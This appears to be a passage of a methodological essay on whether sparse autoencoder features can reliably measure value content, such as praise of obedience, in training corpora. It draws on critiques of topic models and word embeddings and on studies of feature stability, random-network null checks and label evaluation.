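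The two sides largely neglected the comparison needed to judge how large the problem is. Topics change even when only the random start changes, so the effect of removing 1% of the documents is informative only if it is larger than the effect of changing the start. The anecdotal evidence is discouraging. Shadrova (2021), in *Topic models do not model topics*, cites an analysis of more than 3,000 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court in which adding ten texts massively changed the topics and their shares of the corpus.

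Da's fourth step seems too strong. Algee-Hewitt replied that agreement with conclusions from literary history is a legitimate test, and he is right in the sense that a method should reproduce known results before anyone trusts it elsewhere. But this agreement cannot validate the readings that nobody can check in another way, and those are the ones an auditor most wants. For example, a feature count should show more religion in sermons than in software manuals, but passing that easy test gives little reason to trust the count on whether the manuals take obedience for granted.

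The amount of proof a method needs also depends on what it replaces. An essay excerpted in Digital Humanities Now's *Let's fight some more about the digital humanities!* argued that almost no way of interpreting texts could meet the standard Da implied, but it accepted that people who want counting to displace other kinds of interpretation have a heavier burden of proof. A developer who deletes documents based on their SAE features, without reading them, has that heavier burden too.

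By 2020 the idea that scholars should repeat each other's analyses had lasted longer than most of Da's particular verdicts, and it was the subject of a conference panel, *Replication and Computational Literary Studies* (Schöch, van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues, 2020). On the panel, Maria Antoniak and David Mimno discussed word embeddings, which researchers had begun using to measure bias in text collections. The researcher chooses two lists of seed words, such as words for women and words for domestic work, and measures how close together they lie. Antoniak and Mimno found that both the choice of seed words and the order in which the researcher paired them could change the result. If the list for domestic work happens to include a gendered word, the measured bias may come from the list rather than the corpus.

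They also explained how the problem arose. Computer scientists had designed these tests to find bias in a trained embedding, because other software would use the embedding. Humanists and social scientists then used the same tests to compare collections of text, although nobody had originally checked that the tests worked for that purpose. The use of SAEs is now changing in the same way. Researchers built them to explain what happens inside a model and now use them to describe a corpus.

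### Do topic models find topics at all?

Shadrova, a corpus linguist, makes a more basic objection than Da's. It would apply even if LDA gave the same answer every time. Her example is "The King died and then the Queen died". Linguists might take the King and the Queen as its topics, while literary scholars might choose grief and social scientists royalty. Each scholar constructs a category using knowledge from outside the text rather than extracting it from the words, and different purposes call for different categories. LDA has no such purpose, and the software has no setting for "look for grief".

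Her most useful argument for an auditor is that a topic's name may not describe everything counted in its size. For example, a topic's ten most probable words might be "news", "journalist", "TV", "station", "broadcast", "report", "article", "host", "radio" and "cat". Most people would call it "media" and ignore "cat". But the software computes the topic's share of the corpus from all its words, including "cat" and less probable words such as "food", "bed" and "dog", so some of what the analyst reports as media coverage is about pets.

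This error is larger when more of the topic's probability lies in words that don't fit the name. "Cat" does little harm if it accounts for 1% of the topic, but if the ten words the analyst looked at account for only 30%, the analyst named the topic without seeing the other 70%. Shadrova cites a comparison in which some people named twenty topics from their word lists while others read the same newspaper articles closely, and only one of the topics matched the close reading.

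She also asks how much of a sentence is about cats. "Johan is a cat, but Katharina is not a cat" contains the word "cat" twice, while "Johan is a feline" doesn't contain it. A method that treats 2% as twice as much as 1% assumes that meaning adds up the way word counts do.

Her account of LDA is partly inaccurate. LDA fits topics that make the observed documents probable. It does not build them outwards from a single starting word or make them as distinct from each other as possible, as she writes. The "trial" example also shows that the model can sometimes distinguish two meanings of the same spelling, which she says it cannot do. These errors don't affect her objections about names and shares.

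Some historians and philosophers of science use LDA but avoid the word "topic". On their view, LDA finds contexts in which writers choose their words. A traveller's account of South America, for example, may turn to geology and then to the weather, with a different vocabulary for each. This view is easier to defend because the analyst claims only to know which kind of vocabulary a passage draws on, not what it is about. It is also less useful for auditing values, because sermons that praise obedience and essays that mock it can share most of their vocabulary.

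### The SAE as a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, show that the connection between SAEs and topic models is more than an analogy. They define a version of LDA that produces embeddings instead of words. Each embedding represents a whole document as a vector and corresponds to an activation in a language model.

| Step | LDA | Continuous topic model |
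|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw the document's mix of topics | The same |
| 2 | Draw the number of words | Draw the number of contributions |
| 3 | For each word, draw a topic from the mix | For each contribution, draw a topic from the mix |
| 4 | Draw a word from that topic | Draw a direction close to that topic's average direction, and a positive strength |
| 5 | The document is the count of each word | The embedding is the sum of all the contributions (strength times direction), plus random noise |

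The derivation then needs three assumptions:

- *Many small contributions.* The number of contributions grows without limit while each one shrinks, so that the total stays finite.
- *Fixed directions.* Every contribution from a topic points in exactly the same direction.
- *Independent topics.* Once the document's mix is fixed, the total strength of one topic carries no information about the total strength of another.

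If the directions are fixed, the contributions from topic *i* add up to a single strength fᵢ along direction dᵢ. The embedding is then f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus noise. An SAE's decoder rebuilds an activation from the same kind of weighted sum, plus a constant vector.

The remaining task is to work out the strengths from the embedding. A *maximum a posteriori* estimate is the set of strengths that is most probable given both the embedding and what the model assumed before seeing it. To find it, one multiplies the probability of the embedding given the strengths by the prior probability of the strengths, and looks for the maximum. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum. The random noise produces a squared error, and an exponential prior, under which large totals are increasingly improbable, produces a penalty on the total strength:

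loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / 2σ² + β (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and β is the rate at which probability falls as the total grows. Multiplying everything by 2σ² gives the standard SAE loss for directions of length one, with λ = 2σ²β.

The sparsity penalty therefore amounts to a prior assumption that small totals are more likely. In the earlier toy example, an exact reconstruction could use "food safety rules" alone, with a total strength of 5, or "food" and "law" together, with a total of 7. Both fit the text equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. With β = 1, a total of 5 has e² ≈ 7.4 times the prior density of a total of 7, so the SAE uses "food safety rules".

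The derivation has a weak point. One step requires κ, which measures the overall amount of activity, to be large so that the strengths in a document closely follow its mix of topics. But a later step sets κ to 1 to obtain the standard penalty. At that value the strengths can differ greatly from the mix, so they can't safely be read as the document's topic proportions.

The loss is not in doubt, because it also follows from a much simpler model in which each strength is drawn independently from an exponential distribution and multiplied by a fixed direction, with noise added. This model contains no documents or themes and would work equally well for sounds or photographs. So the result shows that one can consistently treat an SAE as a topic model, but not that any particular feature is a theme. Showing that requires looking at what the feature responds to.

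The link is looser for SAEs with a hard limit on the number of active features, such as those in *Qwen-Scope*. Girrbach and Akata show that these SAEs approximate the estimate. Computing it exactly would require searching every possible combination of active topics, but the SAE's encoder simply selects one.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAEs are better suited to discovering themes than to controlling a model through single features. They also turned SAEs into topic models by learning a list of probable words for each feature and merging similar features. On five text collections, a language model rated the resulting topics as more coherent than those of eight neural topic models, though the comparison did not include the original LDA.

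They then did their own distant reading of 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints. Domestic scenes became less common after about 1804, and landscapes and buildings became much more common in the twentieth century. Traditional clothing also declined in the twentieth century, a result Da would surely have considered robust but obvious. The SAE processed only captions written by a language model, not the prints themselves, so part of any trend could come from differences in how that model describes older and newer pictures.

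### Which criticisms carry over

The objection to bags of words applies only partly to SAE features. Shadrova points out that "The Queen of Narnia stepped down" and "The Queen of England stepped down" have nearly the same words but belong to different genres. A language model's activations at "stepped down" can reflect which queen it was, because they depend on the earlier words and their order. But most current models process text from left to right, so their activations do not depend on later words. "Obedience is the highest virtue" therefore produces the same activations at the start of a sermon as at the start of a satire, even if the next sentence makes the satire obvious.

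Counting features can also discard word order again. Jiang and colleagues, for example, recorded only whether each feature was present anywhere in a document. Suppose an SAE has separate features for praise, blame, obedience and mercy. A document that praises obedience and blames mercy has all four, and so does one that praises mercy and blames obedience. Like a bag of words, this record doesn't show which of the two is praised. To tell the documents apart, the analyst would need the SAE to have a feature for praise *of obedience* in particular, and the training objective doesn't guarantee one.

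The objection about rare words applies to SAEs in a different form. Shadrova notes that a common software package for topic models uses only the 10,000 most frequent words, which left out 82.8% of the vocabulary in the collection of German court decisions. An SAE doesn't discard words this way, but its training minimises average loss, so a pattern that appears in one document in a million contributes almost nothing and may never get a feature. The rebuilt vectors also lose some information. Girrbach and Akata's main text SAE accounts for 78.5% of the variation in its embeddings, and some of what distinguishes endorsement from mention could be in the rest.

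Shadrova's objection about names and shares applies to SAE features with little change. A labeller typically sees only a handful of the passages in which a feature is active, but the count includes every such passage. The analyst chooses the number of features and the sparsity penalty, much as earlier analysts chose the number of topics, and the result depends on a random start, as with topic models.

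Another difficulty is that an SAE trained on a language model, unlike LDA, does not model a document's mix of topics. It processes one activation per token, so in the terms of the derivation every token is a separate document, and the model does not specify how thousands of tokens combine into a statement about a web page. Girrbach and Akata keep the document-level mix by using one embedding per document. An analyst who counts a page if any one token activates a feature has added a rule that the derivation does not justify, and a long page has more chances to meet it than a short one.

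The three assumptions suggest what else could go wrong. Squared error is a poor fit if a few large contributions produce each activation, because the possible activations then form separate clumps instead of smooth clouds. The penalty also tends to make estimated strengths too small, so a count may leave out weak signals entirely.

If a topic's direction varies with context, one feature cannot capture it. Praise of obedience might have one direction in sermons and another in dog-training manuals. The SAE would then need two features for it, and an analyst who found only one would underreport how much of this praise the data contains.

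For values, the most important assumption is probably that topics are independent, because values and subjects go together in real text. Suppose two perpendicular directions of length one always occur together, with strengths p and q. Two separate features add p + q to the penalty, while one merged feature adds √(p² + q²), which is always less. So if praise of obedience nearly always comes with scripture in the SAE's training text, and in about the same proportion, training tends to produce one combined feature. That feature could then be active on a neutral commentary on scripture and inactive on a military memoir that praises obedience throughout. Girrbach and Akata suggest that newer SAEs with features arranged in a hierarchy could relax this assumption, but they leave the mathematics to future work. They also warn that embeddings carry sentiment, style and document length along with themes,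 and advise checking results by reading before drawing conclusions about sensitive or sociological data.

Da's advice to read the texts instead is impractical for a corpus of trillions of tokens. But a language model can now read a sample and answer a question about each document, as in Ceron and colleagues' study of political leaning. Features are therefore useful only if they are more accurate than that method, match its accuracy with less compute, or reveal things that nobody thought to ask about.

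Shadrova observes that commercial users of topic models get quick feedback from outside the model, for example when customers respond to a recommendation or ignore it. Literary historians get no such feedback, because the themes are their final result. This distinction favours using features to filter a corpus, because a developer can train one model on the filtered text and another on the original, then measure whether they differ in the way the developer predicted from the features.

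## Whether the same features come back, and whether they beat chance

The dispute between Da and her critics left open whether removing a few documents changes topics more than a new random start does. Antoniak and Mimno had already studied both kinds of change for word embeddings in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018). They trained embeddings repeatedly on the same collections, sometimes keeping the documents fixed and sometimes resampling them. To resample, they drew documents at random, allowing repeats, until they had as many as before. Each new collection repeated some documents and left out more than a third of the originals.

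Antoniak and Mimno found that a word's nearest neighbours depended heavily on which documents were in the collection, especially in small collections. They advised researchers never to rely on a single embedding, but to average over many trained on resampled documents.

Most researchers who test the stability of SAEs change only the random initialization. An auditor's result also depends on the SAE's training text and the choice of reader model, so these tests probably make features look more stable than they would be in an audit.

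### How to match the features of two SAEs

The numbering of features is arbitrary, so feature 2,782 in one SAE usually has nothing to do with feature 2,782 in another. Researchers compare the directions instead. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here are the similarities between two features of SAE A and two of SAE B:

| | B1 | B2 |
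|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| A2 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. If each feature can have only one partner, pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 0.91. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.69. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying every pairing, which would be impractical with thousands of features.

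The algorithm gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so researchers also need a similarity threshold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) match features twice, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. They call a feature shared if both matchings choose the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. Their research group, EleutherAI, explained in an earlier post about this work that 0.7 excludes over 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagree.

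A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and if directions were spread evenly over that space, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. But 0.7 is still an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features counted as shared can respond to noticeably different text.

### What happens when only the random start changes

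Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, two runs shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each run, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. So some features are much more reproducible than others, and many almost never reappear.

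Some of the unmatched features look useful. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". A language model given this label could tell whether a passage activated the feature with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the first feature was possible.

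Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rose with longer training but fell as they added features to the SAE. This complicates an audit of values, because an auditor would want a large SAE, which has more room for specific features such as praise of obedience.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the decoder directions of two SAEs, then average the similarities over all pairs:

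consistency = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here sᵢ is the similarity of the *i*th pair, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of pairs. In the small table above, the consistency is about 0.84. Song and colleagues reached about 0.80 with SAEs of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M.

We can't work out from an average similarity of 0.80 what share of the features came back. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, or four fifths of the pairs could match perfectly while the rest are unrelated. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. Their figure is therefore compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, and it describes what careful tuning can achieve on a small model.

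The average also hides a large difference between common and rare features:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues warn that people who select features for consistency may overlook rare but socially important ones, such as those for minority groups or languages with little text. For the same reason, auditors may overlook a value that few documents express.

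They also checked whether similar directions get similar labels. A language model rated how similar the labels of paired features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. About 17% of pairs fell below 0.58, so for roughly one feature in six, a second run would probably have given the auditor a different description. These ratings come from only 20 pairs in each range.

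Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues got their best results from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the older sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK ones. Part of the disagreement may come from features that are almost never active. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the SAEs with the older penalty had many of these, which lowered their average stability.

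### How much text an SAE needs

Developers judge an SAE mainly by how well it rebuilds activations, and this turns out to be a poor guide to whether its features are reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With only 5 million tokens, the rebuilt activations already preserved nearly all of the language model's ability to predict text. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they counted shared features by the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose:

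| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, older penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens.)

At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for two thirds of the BatchTopK features, but the matched features rarely had similar directions. Such matches can be misleading. In one pair with middling similarity, the feature from the small run responded to cancer and other medical topics, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

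These SAEs may be more alike than independent runs would be. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of features, and in two of them both features have the same number, which would almost never happen by chance if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If the SAEs did share starting weights, an auditor who changed both those weights and the amount of text should expect less overlap than the table shows.

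### Stable features and stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the features that fail to come back matter less than one would expect from their number. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were what they call stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and the remaining 38% were in between. Stability is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments partly because the SAEs are smaller and the matching rule is looser, requiring only that the decoder directions match.

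More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off random groups of features and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions became. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing stable features still did far more damage on both measures. The labels also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, capital letters and punctuation, which an auditor of values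 could ignore.

Their second argument is that the unstable features of one SAE lie mostly in a limited part of the activation space, called a subspace, and those of other SAEs lie in nearly the same subspace. Two SAEs can divide it along different directions, just as two people can describe positions on the same floor with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 were crowded into a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run. They also found the plane, but a feature they placed in it reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. This shows that crowding can cause instability, although Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

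A recurring subspace is not much help to an audit that rests on one feature. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages about obedience:

| | Obeying parents | Obeying the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Mockery | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

One SAE might have separate features for praise and mockery of obedience, with counts of 700 and 300. A second SAE might divide the same subspace into obedience to parents and obedience to the state, with counts of 600 and 400. Both could reconstruct the activations equally well, but the auditor could learn how much of the text praises obedience only from the first. The auditor could instead train a classifier on the whole subspace, but that requires passages already labelled as praise or mockery, so the auditor would no longer be using the features to discover that distinction.

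The argument about damage also has a gap for values, because it relies on the average effect over ordinary text. A feature active in one document in 100,000 has almost no effect on that average, however important it is to the auditor.

Still, an auditor can do much better than trust a single run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept the ones that recurred most often and built a new SAE from them. After a little further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. An auditor who starts from a feature such as "praise of obedience" should at least train a few more SAEs, check whether the feature recurs in them and report how much its count varies.

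### Patterns that appear where nothing happened

A feature that comes back every time can still mean little, because the method itself may produce it. Linguists ran into this problem with word embeddings. Several studies trained separate embeddings on text from different decades and measured how far each word's vector moved. From these distances they derived "laws" of semantic change, including one that frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones.

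In *Outta Control* (2017), Haim Dubossarsky, Daphna Weinshall and Eitan Grossman repeated the analysis on text they had shuffled between the decades. Each "decade" now contained writing from the whole period, so no word could have changed its meaning from one to the next. Rare words still appeared to change more than frequent ones. A rare word's vector is noisier because it depends on fewer examples, so two versions of it differ more even when the meaning stays the same. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the laws about frequency and about words with many senses were largely artefacts, and that a third effect was much weaker than earlier work had claimed.

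The shuffled text provides a null comparison, a repeat of the analysis where the claimed pattern cannot exist. Auditors could also mistake variation between training runs for a difference between corpora. Song and colleagues found that rare features vary most between runs, so an auditor who trained one SAE on each of two corpora would tend to find that rare values differed most, even if the corpora were random halves of the same collection.

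### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An obvious null comparison for a claim about what a model has learned is a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. They randomised all the weights in some versions, and in another they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) and randomised the rest.

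A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. Given only the label, it then judged whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which may be why an earlier study of a one-layer model found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

An SAE can find a direction for "mercy" even in a random network, because the token enters as the same vector every time and the random layers transform that vector in a consistent way. The label "the word mercy" is then easy to write and to check. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input vector with fresh random numbers at every occurrence of a token. This destroyed the consistency, and scores fell to about the level of guessing.

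Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained from random networks, by looking at how many different tokens activate a feature. If a share pᵢ of a feature's activity falls on token *i*, the token entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A feature that is active only on "mercy" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread equally over eight tokens, such as "mercy", "pardon" and six related words, has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent ideas that many words can express. In the random networks, it generally stayed lower and did not rise in this way.

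High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful. Entropy was consistently high in the control with fresh random vectors, where features responded to many tokens because they were not selective. An auditor would want a feature with both high entropy and an accurate label.

Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many of the labels still scored well. The conference version of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore recommends stability as a "faithfulness filter and null check". Stability is more useful for rejecting features than for approving them, because a stable feature may have nothing to do with values, such as one that reliably responds to commas.

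### Random SAEs on a trained model

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept a trained model and randomised part of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- *Frozen decoder.* The feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
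- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions may move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder weights are random and never change. Training sets only the threshold above which each feature is active, and the decoder.

Here are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, at layer 12 of 26:

| SAE | Variation explained | Classification with one feature | Editing facts |
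|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Classification" is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the most relevant feature to detect a property such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.50. "Editing facts" measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering its other output about Paris.

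The interpretability score measures how often a language model, given a feature's label, could tell which passages activated the feature. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 (0.87 in the abstract). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on the standard tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is sound, but it does not mean that SAE features are no better than random ones. No single restricted SAE matches the ordinary one on every test. The abstract's classification figure comes from the frozen decoder, and its editing figure comes from the soft-frozen one. The ordinary SAE explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, and it was significantly better at classification in 21 of them.

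The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows substantial learning. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible perpendicular similarity to 0.31. Classification accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

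A more serious objection is that the encoder of the soft-frozen SAE learns freely. The encoder determines which passages activate a feature, and the interpretability score depends entirely on those passages. A score of 0.88 therefore shows that an SAE can learn sensible activation patterns without learning new directions. It doesn't show that random patterns are easy to label. Freezing the encoder tests this better, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. This comparison is more relevant to an auditor who counts activations, and the ordinary SAE clearly does better in it.

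The classification result should worry auditors more. With the frozen decoder, the best feature beat guessing by 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary SAE. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any distinction in the example texts. So when developers choose filtering features by comparing two groups of texts, as the Qwen Team did for toxicity, good accuracy isn't evidence that the SAE contains a feature for the concept. The classifier may still work on similar texts, but it may be relying on something that happened to accompany the concept in the examples.

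### What SAEs recover when the answer is known

Nobody knows the true features in real activations, if there are any, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions at a time in a 100-dimensional space. They tested the SAEs under ideal conditions, including the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

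When all the true features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200).

Real features differ in how common they are, so in a second test the chance that a feature was active ranged from about 6% to 3 in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

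An SAE can do so well on one measure and so badly on the other because of how Korznikov and colleagues set the feature frequencies. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss more than half of the true features and lose very little accuracy. An auditor who finds no feature for a value has only weak evidence that the value is absent from the text.

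TopK's success fits a theoretical result that Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work. If the data are sums of at most k features, and two SAEs reconstruct enough of the data perfectly using k features at a time, then under certain conditions both must have found the same directions. SAEs never reconstruct real activations perfectly, so real activations don't meet these conditions. On Gemma 2 2B, restricted versions of TopK also stayed close to ordinary TopK, so its advantage on artificial data may not carry over to language models.

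### Putting a number on chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many small regions without allowing for lucky results. The paper proposes that interpretability researchers compare each finding with what the same method produces on networks where the finding cannot be real, and gives a formula for the comparison:

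p = (1 + number of null results at least as good as the real one) / (1 + number of null results)

Suppose an auditor searches an SAE for the feature that best separates 500 passages that praise obedience from 500 that only mention it, and the best feature classifies 78% of them correctly. The auditor then repeats the procedure on 100 networks with random weights, training a new SAE and searching for the best feature each time. If the best feature reaches 78% in 30 of the 100 networks, then p = 31/101, or about 0.31, and the original result is unremarkable. If it reaches 78% in three, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. If it never does, p = 1/101, or about 0.01.

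The added 1s count the real result among the results that chance could have produced, so p can never be zero. With 20 random networks, the smallest p can be is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional limit of 0.05. If one random network did at least as well as the real one, p would be at least 2/21, or about 0.095.

The auditor has to repeat the search on each random network, as well as the final measurement. With 65,536 features, testing each one separately at a threshold of 0.01 would let about 655 through by chance. The usual correction would require p to be below 0.05/65,536, which would take more than a million random networks to reach. Comparing the best real feature with the best feature from each random network avoids the problem, because every search has the same number of chances to find a high score by luck.

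The computation is manageable for a developer. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so 20 random networks of that size would take about 240 GPU-hours, although larger models would need more.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to sentiment, which is closer to value content than most things researchers look for in activations. The researchers averaged the activations in each layer of BERT, an early language model, for 1,000 film reviews and trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. But the same classifiers also did well on activations from 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so a larger sample or a newer model might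 give a different result.

### What a feature from an untrained network can tell an auditor

The same formula works with other null comparisons, which test different things. The auditor could keep the trained network and shuffle the labels "praise" and "mention" among the 1,000 passages. Suppose none of 100 shuffles produces a feature that reaches 78%, while 30 of the 100 random networks do. Then p is about 0.01 against the shuffled labels and 0.31 against the random networks. The feature tracks a real difference between the two groups of passages, but a network can have such a feature without any training.

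The most likely explanation is vocabulary. If passages that praise obedience often contain "virtue" and passages that only mention it often contain "statute", a feature that responds to "virtue" will separate the two kinds of passage fairly well. An SAE can find that feature in an untrained network. In the reading use, counting the feature's activations over a corpus is a valid way to measure how often the word occurs, though a keyword search would take less compute. The auditor would be wrong to report that count as the amount of praise.

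An auditor tracing a model's values to its pretraining data can't use a "virtue" feature as evidence if the same feature appears in a network with random weights. The random network has no training corpus for its features to reflect. Its "virtue" feature exists because the word occurs in the text used to train the SAE. A trained model would have the same feature even if it had learned nothing about virtue from its own corpus.

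## Whether a feature's label says what it responds to

A language model shown the strongest examples of the "virtue" feature might well label it "moral praise", since many of those passages would contain moral praise. That label would be a guess, based on a few examples, about what activates the feature. Scholars who used topic models faced the same problem and were testing topic labels years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

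### Tests of topic labels

*Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), by Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues, introduced the word-intrusion test. People saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and tried to spot it. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everybody picks "apple", so the other five words evidently belong together. If people pick at random, the topic has no theme for a label to name. In the study, the topic models that best predicted unseen documents did not have the most coherent topics, and sometimes had less coherent ones than models that predicted worse.

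This test needs people, so many researchers switched to automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large collection of text. Alexander Hoyle, Pranav Goel and colleagues compared these scores with human judgements in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021). Some models scored clearly higher than others when people saw no such difference. Researchers now score most SAE labels automatically too, using a language model.

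In *Words Alone*, Schmidt pointed out that a label based on a whole collection can hide changes in how a topic is used, even when the topic's top words are coherent. In documents from 1900, a topic labelled "computers" might consist of words about clerks who did sums for a living. A graph of the topic's share by year would then show one steady subject when there were two. Schmidt recommended checking whether the words assigned to a topic differ between early and late documents.

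### How researchers score feature labels

Korznikov and colleagues scored labels with a discrimination test, in which a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) contrasts this with a generation test, in which the model writes new passages from the label and researchers check whether those passages activate the feature.

Suppose a feature is active on praise of children who obey their parents. The label "obedience" scores well on discrimination because it fits every activating passage. It scores poorly on generation because many of the passages written from the label will be about soldiers or taxpayers, which don't activate the feature. The label "daughters who obey their mothers" scores well on generation but poorly on discrimination, because it misses the activating passages about sons or fathers.

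Discrimination tests are easy when the inactive passages are random. The label "obedience" is enough to tell the activating passages from recipes and football reports, whether the feature responds to praise of obedience, mockery of it or the word itself. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder passages, which don't activate the feature but do activate another feature with a similar direction.

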